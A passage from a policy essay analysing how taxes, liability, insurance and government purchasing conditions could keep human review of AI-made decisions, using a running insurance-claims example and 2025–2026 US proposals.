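$$\tau^* = \ell\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

With many firms the tax is 35 cents, half of what a firm saves by automating a task. The firm now gains 35 cents on a task instead of 70, and it stops at 35% of tasks. Whether firms would welcome the tax depends on where the money goes. It raises 12.3 cents per original task, twice the 6.1 cents that firms gain from the restraint, so they would be worse off than in the untaxed race if the government kept the money. A lump-sum rebate would leave them with the full 6.1 cents, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find it more natural to spend the revenue on displaced workers, for example on retraining. That would raise $\eta$, so the tax could shrink over time.

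### Why their other remedies fall short

The tax works because it changes what a firm gains from automating one more task. Several popular remedies do not change how much firms automate. A universal basic income gives everyone more to live on, but it adds the same amount to the industry's sales whatever any firm does, so the gain from automating stays the same. A tax on profits at rate $t$ multiplies a firm's profit by $1-t$, so the level of automation that maximised profit before the tax still does.

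Giving workers shares in their firm helps a little, because they spend some of the profits on the industry's product. With seven firms and the same parameters, the gap between the actual and the efficient rate is 30 percentage points, and it would still be about 26 points if every firm gave its workers all of its profit. No firm would do this voluntarily, because it would bear the full cost of sharing and receive only a small part of the extra sales.

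Bargaining fails for a similar reason. If six of the seven firms formed a coalition, its members would automate 40% of tasks instead of 65%, most of the way to 35%. But each member could gain by quietly automating more, and the others would struggle to notice because automation rates are internal to each firm. This argument assumes that firms play the game only once, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that repeated dealings would save the agreement, because a firm that has automated is unlikely to undo it when the others punish it.

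Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's claim that only a tax can correct the problem is a little stronger than their algebra supports. If the law required firms to pay each displaced worker severance of 35% of the wage, then with many firms automation would fall to the same 35% of tasks, because severance is also a charge on each automated task. They consider severance inadequate because owners who had to pay it would jointly prefer still less automation, and competition would still prevent this.

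### What the model leaves out

The model covers one period and has identical firms. In the basic version, no firm grows, goes bankrupt or enters with a different way of working, so there is no selection. A firm that automates less forgoes some savings but keeps its equal share of the market. One extension adds free entry. Another lets AI produce more per task than a person, so firms automate more in the hope of taking customers from each other, but those gains cancel out when they all do it.

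The result also needs $\lambda$ to be large. People may plausibly spend half their income on consumer goods in general, but laid-off claims adjusters spend much less of theirs on claims handling. If they spent 1% of it there, the corrective tax would be less than a cent per dollar of wages. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a single-sector model understates the problem, since the adjusters' lost spending also hurts grocers and landlords. That seems right, but the harm would then fall on other industries, and insurers would have no common interest in the tax.

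There is little sign of the problem yet. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* notes that economists have not seen major job displacement from AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe their contribution as identifying a vulnerability, and they suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, a combination that ordinary models of cost-cutting technology would not predict.

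The larger difficulty for human review is that the tax falls on displacement. An insurer that replaces a hundred adjusters with AI and ten careful reviewers pays the tax on ninety jobs. An insurer founded last year with no adjusters or reviewers has displaced nobody, so it pays no tax. The model excludes this case because every firm in it starts with a full staff. But selection works partly through new firms, and a tax on layoffs would give them an advantage.

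### Charges and profit taxes under selection

In the running example, the tax that corrects for lost spending would be smaller than the $1 a claim needed for parity. It would be 35 cents a claim if the $1 of review is all wages and the proportions above hold. With that tax, delegating insurers would grow 16.5% a year and reach half the market after about 38 years instead of 25.

Both figures assume that insurers pay the charge. If they can avoid it with a clerk's 10-cent signature, 90 cents of the gap remains whether the charge is 35 cents or $5.

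A 50% profit tax slows selection, although Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model correctly shows that it gives no manager a reason to change course. Firms in the running example grow by reinvesting their profits, so the tax halves both growth rates, to 5% and 10%, and delays the half-way point to about 47 years.

| Measure | Yearly growth, reviewing and delegating firms | Years until delegating firms have half the market |
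|---|---|---|
| None | 10% and 20% | 25 |
| 35-cent charge, which firms pay | 10% and 16.5% | 38 |
| $1 charge, which firms pay | 10% and 10% | Never |
| Charge that a signature avoids | 10% and 19% | 28 |
| 50% tax on all profit | 5% and 10% | 47 |
| 50% tax on profit above $1 a claim | 10% and 15% | 49 |

The profit tax makes the industry go through nearly the same changes at half speed. With or without it, the reviewing firms' volume has grown roughly tenfold by the time the delegating firms catch up. A 90% tax would delay the catch-up by about two centuries, but delegating firms would still gain every year. The delay is shorter if investors fund expansion, because growth then depends less on retained profit. It disappears if firms can deduct the whole cost of expanding in the year they pay it, as American firms can for much of their equipment. A firm that reinvests everything then owes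 no tax, and delegating firms again catch up in 25 years.

A tax on unusually high profits takes money only from the faster-growing firms. At 100% on everything above $1 a claim, it would leave both kinds of insurer with the same profit per claim, and the tax office would not need to know whether anyone had read a file. But it would take all the extra profit from a reviewing insurer that found an honest way to save money, which is a good reason to set the rate lower. Firms can also avoid the tax by moving profits abroad, for example by overpaying a foreign parent company for software.

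### What a tax office can observe

The proposals differ mainly in their tax base, meaning what they tax. A good base for protecting human review has to be visible to the tax office, hard to disguise, and larger for firms without review than for firms with it.

| Base | What the tax office can see | A cheap way out | Does real review lower the bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced jobs | Payroll records, reported layoffs | Leave vacancies unfilled, or start a new firm without staff | Only through the reviewers' jobs |
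| Robots | Machines that firms buy | Call the machine ordinary equipment, or use software | No |
| Tokens, computing or electricity | Suppliers' meters and bills | Run a model on one's own computers, or buy abroad | No |
| Unreviewed decisions | Records of who signed | Sign without reading | Yes |

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that a tax office would need to know how much each firm automates to apply their tax. They think it could estimate this from mandatory reporting, payroll records and audits of purchases, which rival firms could not do for themselves. Congress may require some of this reporting even without a tax. According to CBS News, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley have proposed making large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Fortune (2026) describes a separate bipartisan bill to improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI is a substantial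 factor. But if reporting AI-related layoffs triggered a tax, firms would have a reason to blame those layoffs on the economy instead.

Robots are hard to define. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026) quotes Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, asking "What counts as one robot?" He has the same doubt about tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that language models process.

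Tokens are easier to count than he suggests, at least for the company that sells them. In The American Prospect, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, pointed out that AI companies already track usage to bill their largest customers. But a token tax would do little to protect human review, because insurers that review decisions use tokens too. In the running example, both insurers have the same AI system draft the same decision. One has a person check it, and the other pays without a check. Both use the same number of tokens, so the tax raises their costs equally and leaves the $1 gap between them unchanged. Only a firm whose adjusters work without AI would gain an advantage.

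Unreviewed decisions are the right tax base in principle, but they are the hardest to observe. A tax office would face the same problem as an inspector enforcing a mandate, and planting errors to test whether reviewers catch them would probably be the best solution for both. Governments therefore face a trade-off between taxing something that is easy to measure but has little to do with review, and taxing the absence of review using records that are easy to fake.

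### How large economists think a robot tax should be

Economists have mostly studied robot taxes as a way to share income, and they tend to favour small or temporary ones. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, use a model in which people choose what skills to acquire and automation gets steadily cheaper. In their model, it is best to tax robots while today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupation, are still working. After they retire, the best tax is zero, because younger people could choose their occupations with automation in mind.

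Costinot and Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, derive formulas for the best tax on a technology from evidence on how it affects the distribution of wages. MIT's *Should we tax robots?* reports their US estimate as 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. They also find that the best tax may fall as automation deepens, even while inequality rises. The best tax on AI could differ because AI affects different people. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that a tax on AI becomes optimal once people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones.

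Taxes of this size would do little about selection. Suppose a delegating insurer uses AI equipment worth $1 for each claim it handles in a year. A yearly tax of 3.7% costs it 3.7 cents a claim, and delegating insurers would reach half the market in about 26 years instead of 25. A tax that ended with the current generation would only delay the change. If a $1 charge held the delegating share at 10% for thirty years and then expired, the 25-year climb to half the market would begin thirty years late. The economists are pursuing a different aim, and a government that wanted to preserve human review for its own sake would have to defend a much larger tax than concern about wages can justify.

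South Korea has come closest to adopting a robot tax, by reducing a subsidy. In 2017 the government announced that it would cut a tax credit for investment in automation by up to two percentage points. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an evaluation suggesting that the policy may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. It also cites scholars who doubt that anyone can define, administer or justify robot taxes. The cut is easy to administer because firms declare their own automation when they apply for the credit. But the cut cannot exceed the credit itself. For an insurer that invests $1 per claim in automation, a cut of two percentage points costs 2 cents per claim.

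### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

American politicians produced a run of proposals in 2026. None of them taxes missing review, and most would barely register in the running example.

The closest thing to a tax on automated work is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Rep. Greg Casar introduced in the U.S. Congress on 6 August. It was referred to two House committees the same day. According to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), large AI companies would pay a tax on the value of the tokens they sell or on their AI revenue, whichever is higher. The rate would rise with unemployment, and the money would fund public jobs. PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking service, gives the starting rates as 2% for tokens and 3% for revenue. If the AI that drafts a claims decision costs 20 cents, a 3% tax passed on in full adds 0.6 cents. Adding $1 would take a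 500% rate, and an insurer whose staff review the AI's decisions would still pay the same tax as one whose staff don't.

A firm could avoid a tax on AI companies by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers. The bill addresses this by taxing the firm itself if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. The tax office then has to establish why the firm installed the model, which brings back the difficulty of proving displacement.

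Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill in September that CBS News describes as three taxes on the AI industry: 5% of digital advertising revenue, a tax on AI usage, and a 50% tax on excess profits. The bill would also set up a trust fund for workers and jobseekers, according to his office (*Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). The tax columnist Andrew Leahey (2026) objects to how the bill measures usage, pointing out that it defines a unit of computational processing as 10 kilobytes of binary data. If that covers the files a model reads, an insurance claim with twenty 3-megabyte photographs of a flooded kitchen would be about 6,000 units, while a typed letter describing the same damage would be less than one.

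Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of AI companies, "not on the profits", as Thomson Reuters quotes him. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that it would apply to companies with at least $200 million of annual AI revenue and make them separate their AI business from the rest. The article also warns that the number of "AI companies" is massive. Whatever its merits as a way to share wealth, the tax would not raise an insurer's cost of dropping human review. According to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026), the bill has been in the Senate Finance Committee since 18 June.

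Taxes on data centres have the best prospects. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a bill by Representative Andrea Salinas that would charge larger data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. If a claim took a tenth of a kilowatt-hour to process, which is probably an overestimate, the charge would be a tenth of a cent. Senator Ron Wyden's plan would tax data-centre operators' gross receipts at a "low single-digit rate", according to the Senate Finance Committee (2026) white paper. The plan has unusually extensive provisions for relocation. Route Fifty's *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026) reports that it covers data centres in space and would impose a withholding tax on payments to any that their owners label as non-American.

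Virginia has introduced a tax on data-centre electricity, which TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes as the first in the nation, but lawmakers kept a sales tax exemption for the equipment inside data centres. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and Wyden is due to chair the Finance Committee in 2027. *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), by Akin, a law firm with a commercial interest in clients' worries about new taxes, still considers Congress more likely to withdraw existing tax breaks than to adopt Wyden's new tax in full.

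Some AI executives have backed the general idea. Jacobs writes in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* that Sam Altman of OpenAI has supported taxes linked to automated labour, and the Tax Foundation lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the advocates of AI taxes. General support for taxing the industry commits a company to little until the tax has a base and a rate.

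Many economists who work on tax policy are less enthusiastic about taxing AI. Leddy reports that they expect a specific AI tax to slow adoption and achieve less than its supporters hope, and that they would prefer to reform how the United States taxes capital in general. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that politicians chose a tax before asking what they wanted to achieve and how a tax could help. The Tax Foundation argues that special rules for data centres would draw arbitrary lines and may push investment overseas. These are objections to taxing AI as an industry. A charge on unreviewed insurance decisions would apply to decisions about American customers wherever the computers were, so the investment objection would be weaker against it, but the objection about arbitrary lines would be somewhat stronger.

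### Paying for reviewers instead

A government can also make review cheaper. According to Jacobs, Senator Elizabeth Warren complains that the tax code penalises hiring people and rewards buying equipment. Removing the penalty would help only a little. American employers pay payroll tax of a little under 8% on most wages, so abolishing it would cut the cost of review from $1 to about 93 cents and move the half-way point by about two years.

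Larger subsidies for review cost a lot while most firms do it, and they can attract firms that only pretend to review. If the government pays $1 for every signed claim, an insurer whose clerks sign without reading also collects the dollar and keeps its 90-cent advantage over an honest insurer.

Subsidising reviewers' wages avoids part of this problem. Suppose the government pays half of those wages and charges 50 cents for each openly unreviewed claim. Honest review then costs the insurer 50 cents, the same as open delegation. A sham review costs 5 cents instead of 10, and the saving from faking it falls from 90 cents to 45, because faking saves wages and the insurer now pays only half of them. Sham firms would need about 57 years to reach half the market, compared with 28 under a charge alone. In the first year of the example, the subsidy would cost $450 for the 900 reviewed claims, while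 the charge would raise $50 if it is paid on the other 100. Firms would also relabel existing staff as reviewers to collect the subsidy.

Reviewers may be inattentive even if they cost less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a working paper by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that as AI becomes more reliable, giving people an incentive to oversee it properly becomes prohibitively expensive.

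### Liability as a charge that arrives with harm

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its decisions cause whether or not it was careless. This works like a tax on bad decisions, which the firm pays only when someone suffers one and proves it. Suppose an AI system makes an error in one claim in a hundred, a careful reviewer would catch 60% of those errors, each error costs the claimant $X$ on average, and victims recover a share $p$ of their losses. Review then saves the firm $0.01 \times 0.6 \times pX$ in damages per claim, and it pays for itself when

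$$0.006\,pX \ge \$1$$

If every victim recovers in full, this requires an average loss of $167 per error. Victims would have to recover at least 83% of their losses on a $200 phone screen, but one-sixtieth would be enough on a $10,000 kitchen. Liability therefore falls most heavily where mistakes are expensive, unlike a flat charge, and no official has to estimate the harm in advance.

Under strict liability, a firm gains nothing by having staff sign files they haven't read. An insurer that pays a clerk 10 cents to sign an unread file owes the same damages as one that openly delegates to AI, so it has wasted the 10 cents. A negligence rule lacks this advantage, because a firm escapes liability by showing that it took reasonable care, and the signatures may look like care.

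The firms in the example handle claims for a fee, so an order to pay $10,000 is a real loss to them. If an insurer that pays claims from its own money wrongly refuses a $10,000 claim and a court orders it to pay, it loses only the legal costs and some interest, and it keeps the money it owed to claimants who never sued. Liability closes the gap for such a firm only if courts award more than the original debt. Many American states allow this when an insurer has refused in bad faith, but bad faith is harder to show when an automated system refused the claim by mistake.

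#### Insurance

Firms can insure themselves against damages, and whether those that skip review still pay more then depends on how liability insurers set premiums. If an error causes an average loss of $167 and firms must compensate it in full, expected damages are $1.67 for an unreviewed claim and 67 cents for a reviewed one. If the insurer cannot tell the firms apart and a tenth of all claims are unreviewed, it charges everyone about 77 cents per claim, and the delegating firm regains its full $1 advantage.

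If the premium follows each firm's own record of losses, the advantage goes away again. That is practical for a firm with a million claims, which would make about 10,000 errors without review and 4,000 with it. It is much less practical for a new firm with no record, and many delegators are new firms. A liability insurer could send its own inspectors, who would have a stronger motive than government inspectors to find out whether reviewers were actually reviewing, since their employer pays for the errors.

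#### Bankruptcy

A firm cannot pay more than it owns, so liability may charge it less than the harm it is expected to cause. Suppose an unreviewed system works well except that, in one year out of a hundred, a fault causes harm averaging $100 on every claim handled that year. The expected harm is $1 a claim, and full liability would give parity if the firm could pay all the damages. But a firm in the example has only about $10 of capital per claim. If the fault occurs, the firm loses that $10 and closes, and the victims are not compensated for the other $90. The expected charge is therefore about 10 cents a claim.

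The firm also has little reason to save for a disaster that would ruin it anyway. Delegating firms keep growing 20% a year while about one in a hundred closes each year, so their overall growth rate is 18.8% and they hold half the market after about 29 years. In a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the legal scholar and economist Steven Shavell described the general problem that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might do take too little care and buy too little insurance. A large firm can deliberately create the same situation by putting its delegated business in a subsidiary with few assets.

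The usual answer is compulsory insurance that covers the whole loss. At a fair price, this costs the delegating firm $1 a claim and restores parity. But if most delegating firms use the same AI model, the fault hits them all in the same year, and a liability insurer that covers many of them may fail too. Some insurers have begun to withdraw. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. If nobody sold the compulsory insurance, the requirement would amount to a ban on delegating.

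#### Slow harm

When harm takes years to appear, a firm can grow before it has to pay. Suppose each unreviewed claim causes $1 of harm, and the firm pays that $1 ten years later. A firm growing 18% a year handles about five times as many claims as it did ten years ago, so damages on the old claims come to only about 19 cents per current claim. These delayed damages lengthen the time delegating firms take to reach half the market from 25 years to only about 28, even though the firms eventually pay for all the harm. Requiring firms to reserve $1 when they settle each claim would fix this, but someone would have to know about the harm by then.

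When harm is slow to appear, a firm can also operate for decades before lawsuits bankrupt it. Diseases caused by asbestos can take decades to develop, and Johns-Manville, a leading American asbestos manufacturer, sold the material for most of the twentieth century before victims' lawsuits led it to file for bankruptcy in 1982.

Some harm never leads to a lawsuit. A claimant who doesn't know that an insurer wrongly refused their claim will not sue, and nobody can sue an insurer over institutions in general coming to depend less on people. Liability also doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine prevents the errors. If a second AI system catches 60% of them for 5 cents a claim, a sensible firm under strict liability will buy that system and dismiss its reviewers.

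## Public purchasing and subsidies with human-review conditions

Liability leaves firms free to replace reviewers with software, but a customer who wants people to check the work can require it in the contract. Governments are among the largest such customers, and they can make human review a condition of sale without regulating firms that choose not to sell to them.

### What reserving a fifth of the market does

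Suppose that in the running example a government pays for a fifth of all claims handling, perhaps because it runs a flood-insurance scheme, and it requires human review of those claims. At first this changes nothing, because reviewing insurers start with 90% of the market and already handle the government's claims. Delegating insurers find all the customers they can handle in the other 80% of the market, and they still reach half the total market after about 25 years.

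The reservation starts to matter once delegating insurers have taken everything else. By then the ratio of delegated to reviewed claims has risen from 1 to 9 to 4 to 1, which takes

$$t = \frac{\ln 36}{\ln(1.2/1.1)} \approx 41 \text{ years}$$

After that, the delegating share stays at 80%, as long as the government pays enough. The government's demand grows with the market, and at $10 a claim, reviewing insurers grow only 10% a year, too slowly to keep up. At $11, they would earn $2 a claim, grow 20% a year and keep pace.

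In a market that has stopped growing, the effect comes sooner, because the price of ordinary claims falls below reviewing insurers' costs, say to $8.50. If the government pays $9.50 for reviewed claims, both kinds of firm earn 50 cents a claim. Reviewing insurers then handle only the government's 200 claims a year and give up the other 800.

A purchasing rule that reserves one-fifth of demand for suppliers with human review sets a minimum level of review but does not protect it in the other 80%. That minimum would keep some trained reviewers in work and let other customers buy from suppliers that still employ them.

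### When firms treat all customers alike

The floor could be higher if insurers that review the government's claims reviewed everyone else's too. An insurer in the growing market might handle 10,000 claims a year, earning $1 on each reviewed claim and $2 on each unreviewed one. It could review every claim, run separate processes for government and other claims, or give up the government's business and delegate the rest to AI. A second process would add a fixed yearly cost for separate software, training and records.

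| Government's share of the insurer's claims | Yearly cost of a second process | Profit if it reviews everything | Profit if it runs two processes | Profit if it drops the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1,000 | $10,000 | **$17,000** | $16,000 |
| 20% | $5,000 | $10,000 | $13,000 | **$16,000** |
| 60% | $1,000 | $10,000 | **$13,000** | $8,000 |
| 60% | $5,000 | **$10,000** | $9,000 | $8,000 |

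The insurer reviews everything only in the last row. A costly second process is necessary for this but not sufficient, because an insurer that sells mostly to private customers would sooner lose the government. (The last column assumes that it can't replace the lost claims. If it could, leaving would look better still.)

A separate process for some customers is expensive when all customers share a production line. Carmakers have often built cars for many American states to California's stricter emission standards because separate designs cost more. Insurers can separate claims more easily, because software can check one field in the file, send the government's claims to a reviewer and pay the rest. I therefore expect most insurers to meet a human-review condition through a separate unit.

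A government can attach a human-review condition to the whole firm, so that a contractor cannot apply it only to its government work. American affirmative action rules for federal contractors covered every site of a contracting firm, including those that did no federal work. *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) cites a Labor Department estimate that such contractors employ about a quarter of the American workforce. A whole-firm condition can therefore cover much more work than the government buys.

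It also drives bidders away. The insurer in the table, with 20% of its claims from the government, would leave unless the government paid over $3 extra per claim. The insurer could also put the government's work in a separate company, so the rule would have to count companies under common ownership as one firm.

### Federal rules on buying AI

Two April 2025 memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets management rules for US federal agencies, come closest to a purchasing condition at national level. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), also called M-25-21, covers agencies' own use of AI. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on, for example, someone's access to insurance, credit or government services.

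For these uses, agencies must test the system beforehand, assess its impact, train its operators and provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases". People affected by a decision must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. These rules do not require a person to check each decision before it takes effect. An appeal costs the insurer money only when someone files one, as with the right to ask for review in Article 22 of the GDPR.

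The companion memorandum on purchasing, the Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), requires contracts for AI systems to ensure compliance with these minimum practices wherever a high-impact use is involved. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, and to renewals after that date.

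The memorandum on purchasing leaves out AI that a contractor chooses to use "incidentally" and that the contract doesn't require. It covers an agency that buys claims-handling software, but may not cover one that hires an insurer to handle claims under a contract that doesn't mention AI, even if the insurer delegates every claim to AI. The memorandum on use might still apply, since it extends to AI used on an agency's behalf, but the contract would not mention it. Agencies have to consider making contractors disclose their use of AI, but they don't have to require it.

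When agencies evaluate a system independently, they must use their own test data, which the vendor should not be able to see. Agencies could also plant errors in hidden cases like these to test a contractor's reviewers, so the provision could protect review more than its drafters probably intended.

Each agency must appoint a Chief AI Officer, who can also waive a minimum practice if following it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer has to report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days, recertify it every year and normally publish a summary. Pilot programmes of limited scale and duration need no waiver. An agency with a backlog of claims could plausibly call human review an impediment, so it matters that outsiders can at least count the published summaries.

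In December 2025, a further memorandum, M-26-04, added conditions on the political neutrality of the language models that agencies buy, which is a separate matter from human review. In May 2026, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of national AI policies, still described M-25-22 as guidance to agencies.

### New York's vanishing condition

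New York State went further on paper. The New York State Senate's *Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act* (2023), known as the LOADinG Act, barred state agencies and firms acting on their behalf from using or buying automated systems for decisions about benefits or people's rights without "continued and operational meaningful human review". Reviewers had to understand the system, be trained in it and have the authority to change its decisions. Like Article 26 of the AI Act, the definition didn't mention time for review.

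The human-review condition never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2024, but its main provisions were not due to apply for a year. Two months later an amending law removed the review condition and the purchasing ban, leaving agencies to disclose their automated employment tools and contribute to a public inventory of AI systems (New York State Senate, 2025). In December 2025 Hochul signed an expansion that restored part of the review requirement for all government agencies. By February 2026 another amendment had repealed that as well (New York State Senate, 2026).

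Protections for public employees did survive. An agency may not use AI in a way that displaces its employees or transfers their existing duties to an AI system. These protections now also cover counties, cities, school districts and public universities, and expire in July 2028. *Legislative Victory* (2026), a summary by the public-sector union CSEA for its members, presents the law as protection against displacement.

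The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that opposes the job protections, traces this history through all four laws in *New York’s LOADinG Act*. Its account of the repeals matches the bills. Its complaint that the law prevents AI from doing almost any task that civil servants now do seems overstated, because an employee who keeps the duty can still use AI to help with it, and the institute concedes that a drafting assistant might fall outside the definition.

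Both repeals were negotiated privately, so the public record doesn't explain them. One reason may be that public employees have unions that notice when a protection disappears, whereas the people who benefit from human review mostly don't know in advance that they will need it. The surviving rules keep existing duties with human workers, which in some offices may be stronger than a review requirement. But they don't reserve any demand for private firms that use human review, and they don't cover new duties, because the first amendment deleted the ban on giving future work to AI.

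### Subsidies for films and call centres

A subsidy can carry a similar condition. A New York bill from 2023 would have denied the state's film production tax credit to applicants who used AI that displaced people in their productions. The effect of such a rule depends on how much a producer loses by breaking it.

Suppose a production with a $10 million budget needs a crowd scene, which would cost $20,000 with extras or $5,000 with AI. With a 30% credit on all spending, the producer pays $14,000 for extras or $3,500 for AI, so AI saves $10,500. If the credit excludes spending on AI, the AI crowd costs the full $5,000 and still saves $9,000. If using AI forfeits the credit on the entire budget, the producer loses $3 million, far more than AI saves on the scene.

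The whole-production rule works for the same reason as a whole-firm rule, and its penalty is far larger than parity requires. This gives producers a strong reason to hide small uses of AI, and lawmakers a reason to write exceptions for ordinary editing software. The rule does not affect films that would not have qualified for the credit anyway.

The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in July 2025, would make companies that move call-centre work abroad ineligible for new federal grants and guaranteed loans. It would also require companies to tell callers when they are dealing with AI and to transfer them on request to a person in the United States. The funding penalty targets relocation more than automation, so a firm that replaced its American agents with AI in an American data centre would need only enough staff to take the transfers.

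### Whether the change outlasts the contract

If contract conditions changed firms permanently, a government could buy from different firms each year and gradually spread human review through an industry. The best evidence that conditions can have lasting effects comes from Conrad Miller's study of President Johnson's 1965 Executive Order 11246. The order required firms with at least 50 employees and a federal contract worth $50,000 or more to make "good faith" efforts to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce.

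Miller used employers' annual reports to the government from 1978 to 2004. His main sample has 36,030 workplaces that became federal contractors during this period and later stopped. He measured how the Black share of their employees changed around the time they became contractors and around the time they stopped, and compared this with the change at workplaces that never held a contract. The timing of a firm's first or last contract depends mostly on what the government happens to be buying, so he treated it as nearly random.

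Before the first contract, the Black share moved in parallel in the two groups. Five years after that contract, the share had risen by about 0.9 percentage points relative to the comparison group, on a base of around 14%. It rose by about another 0.8 points in the five years after the contracts ended, when the rule no longer applied. The workplaces tended to shrink after losing their contracts, but the change in their hiring persisted.

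Miller's evidence suggests that hope of another contract does not explain why firms kept up the effort. Former contractors were about as likely to win a future contract as firms that had never held one, and the change persisted equally whether or not a firm won one. He suggests that the rule led firms to invest in better ways of judging applicants, such as trained personnel staff, job tests and links with schools. Once a firm has paid for these, it gains by continuing to use them. He cannot rule out other explanations, such as employers revising their beliefs about Black workers.

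These effects arose under light enforcement. Officials reviewed about 1% of covered workplaces in 2004, and only 43 companies had lost the right to federal contracts by 2001. However, *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* applies a design based on Miller's to later data, from 2000 to 2014, and finds no effect on hiring or employment shares for any minority group. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

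Human review probably would not persist in the same way. A better hiring test costs money once and then pays for itself, but a reviewer costs $1 on every claim. When the contract ends, a firm can save that dollar by dismissing its reviewers, and rivals that never had reviewers already save it. Review would outlast the contract mainly where firms had underestimated its value, for example if they discover that reviewers prevent larger losses than expected or that private customers value them.

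### Front companies and pass-through contracts

Reserved contracts attract firms that only appear to qualify. Pennsylvania reserved a share of the work in its transport contracts for businesses owned by people from disadvantaged groups. From 1993 to 2008, Schuylkill Products, which made concrete bridge beams and did not qualify, obtained more than $136 million of this work through Marikina Construction, a small Connecticut firm that did.

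Marikina received a small fee for letting Schuylkill use its name. Schuylkill's employees did the work, carried Marikina business cards and covered the logos on their vehicles with Marikina signs. A jury convicted Schuylkill's former president, Joseph Nagle, in 2012. The scheme lasted fifteen years, even though it is easy to record who owns and runs a company. The beams worked, so people driving across the bridges had no reason to complain.

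In pass-through subcontracting, a real firm that qualifies hands nearly all the work to one that doesn't. In October 2010 the Small Business Administration, which oversees federal contracts reserved for small firms, suspended GTSI, a large technology supplier, from government work. The agency had evidence that GTSI was doing the work on reserved contracts won by small firms. It lifted the suspension within weeks, after GTSI accepted outside monitoring and two senior executives resigned.

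A small insurer with human reviewers could win a government contract that requires human review, then pass most of the claims to an insurer that delegates them to AI. Suppose the contract pays $9.50 a claim and the small insurer keeps a fee of 25 cents on each claim it passes on. The delegating insurer spends $8 on each of these claims and earns $1.25, compared with 50 cents on an ordinary claim in the market that has stopped growing. The small insurer can show an inspector its reviewers, who may do excellent work on the few claims it keeps. A contract can limit subcontracting or extend the review condition to every subcontractor, but the government then has to find out who actually handled each claim.

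Contracts have some advantages over general mandates for enforcing human review. Losing bidders have a motive to investigate the winner, and in the United States the winner's own employees do too. The False Claims Act lets private individuals sue over false claims for federal money and keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers, which can be three times its loss.

If a court valued the missing review at $1 a claim, an insurer with 100,000 sham reviews would owe $300,000 in damages, before any fixed penalties. The clerk who reported them would receive $45,000 to $90,000, perhaps a year's pay. Faking a review saves 90 cents, so at $3 a claim it stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection and a successful lawsuit exceeds 30%. The inspections described earlier could not provide nearly so high a chance, but here it depends on whether any one of the clerks reports the sham reviews.

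### The buyer's own temptation

In the market that has stopped growing, the government pays $1,900 for 200 reviewed claims, 12% more than the $1,700 they would cost without review. This is far cheaper than subsidising every reviewed claim, but the government bears the extra cost directly. The same $1,900 would pay for about 223 claims without review, and people waiting for a decision would notice the difference.

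Review time adds up across a whole administration. The Manhattan Institute cites an estimate from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, that the UK's central government carries out about 143 million complex but repetitive transactions a year that are highly automatable. Saving a minute on each would free about 1,200 person-years of work. By the same arithmetic, having a person review each one for two minutes, as in the running example, would take about 2,400 person-years.

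The officials who enforce a human-review condition are also responsible for the budget and the backlog. The federal memorandum that requires human oversight also directs agencies to remove unnecessary requirements and adopt AI faster. According to the Manhattan Institute, an April 2025 audit by the New York state comptroller found that the state had no process for monitoring whether agencies followed the human-oversight requirements in its AI policy. An agency that discovers sham review at a contractor must either pay more for real review or explain why it had not noticed, so it may avoid checking.

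Temporary waivers could do lasting damage, because reviewing insurers that depend on the government's claims have nowhere else to sell. If a budget crisis leads the government to buy claims processing without human review for two years, few reviewing insurers may be left when it wants them back. In *What Happens to Contractors After States Ban Affirmative Action?*, Rosa found that when American states ended preferences for minority- and women-owned contractors, the existing firms gradually shrank but were no more likely to close than other businesses, although new ones became relatively less common. But those firms could presumably compete for other work on roughly equal terms, whereas a reviewing insurer would have to sell a service for $8.50 that costs it $9 to provide, so it would probably close or dismiss its reviewers.

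## Labels for human-made goods and human-run services

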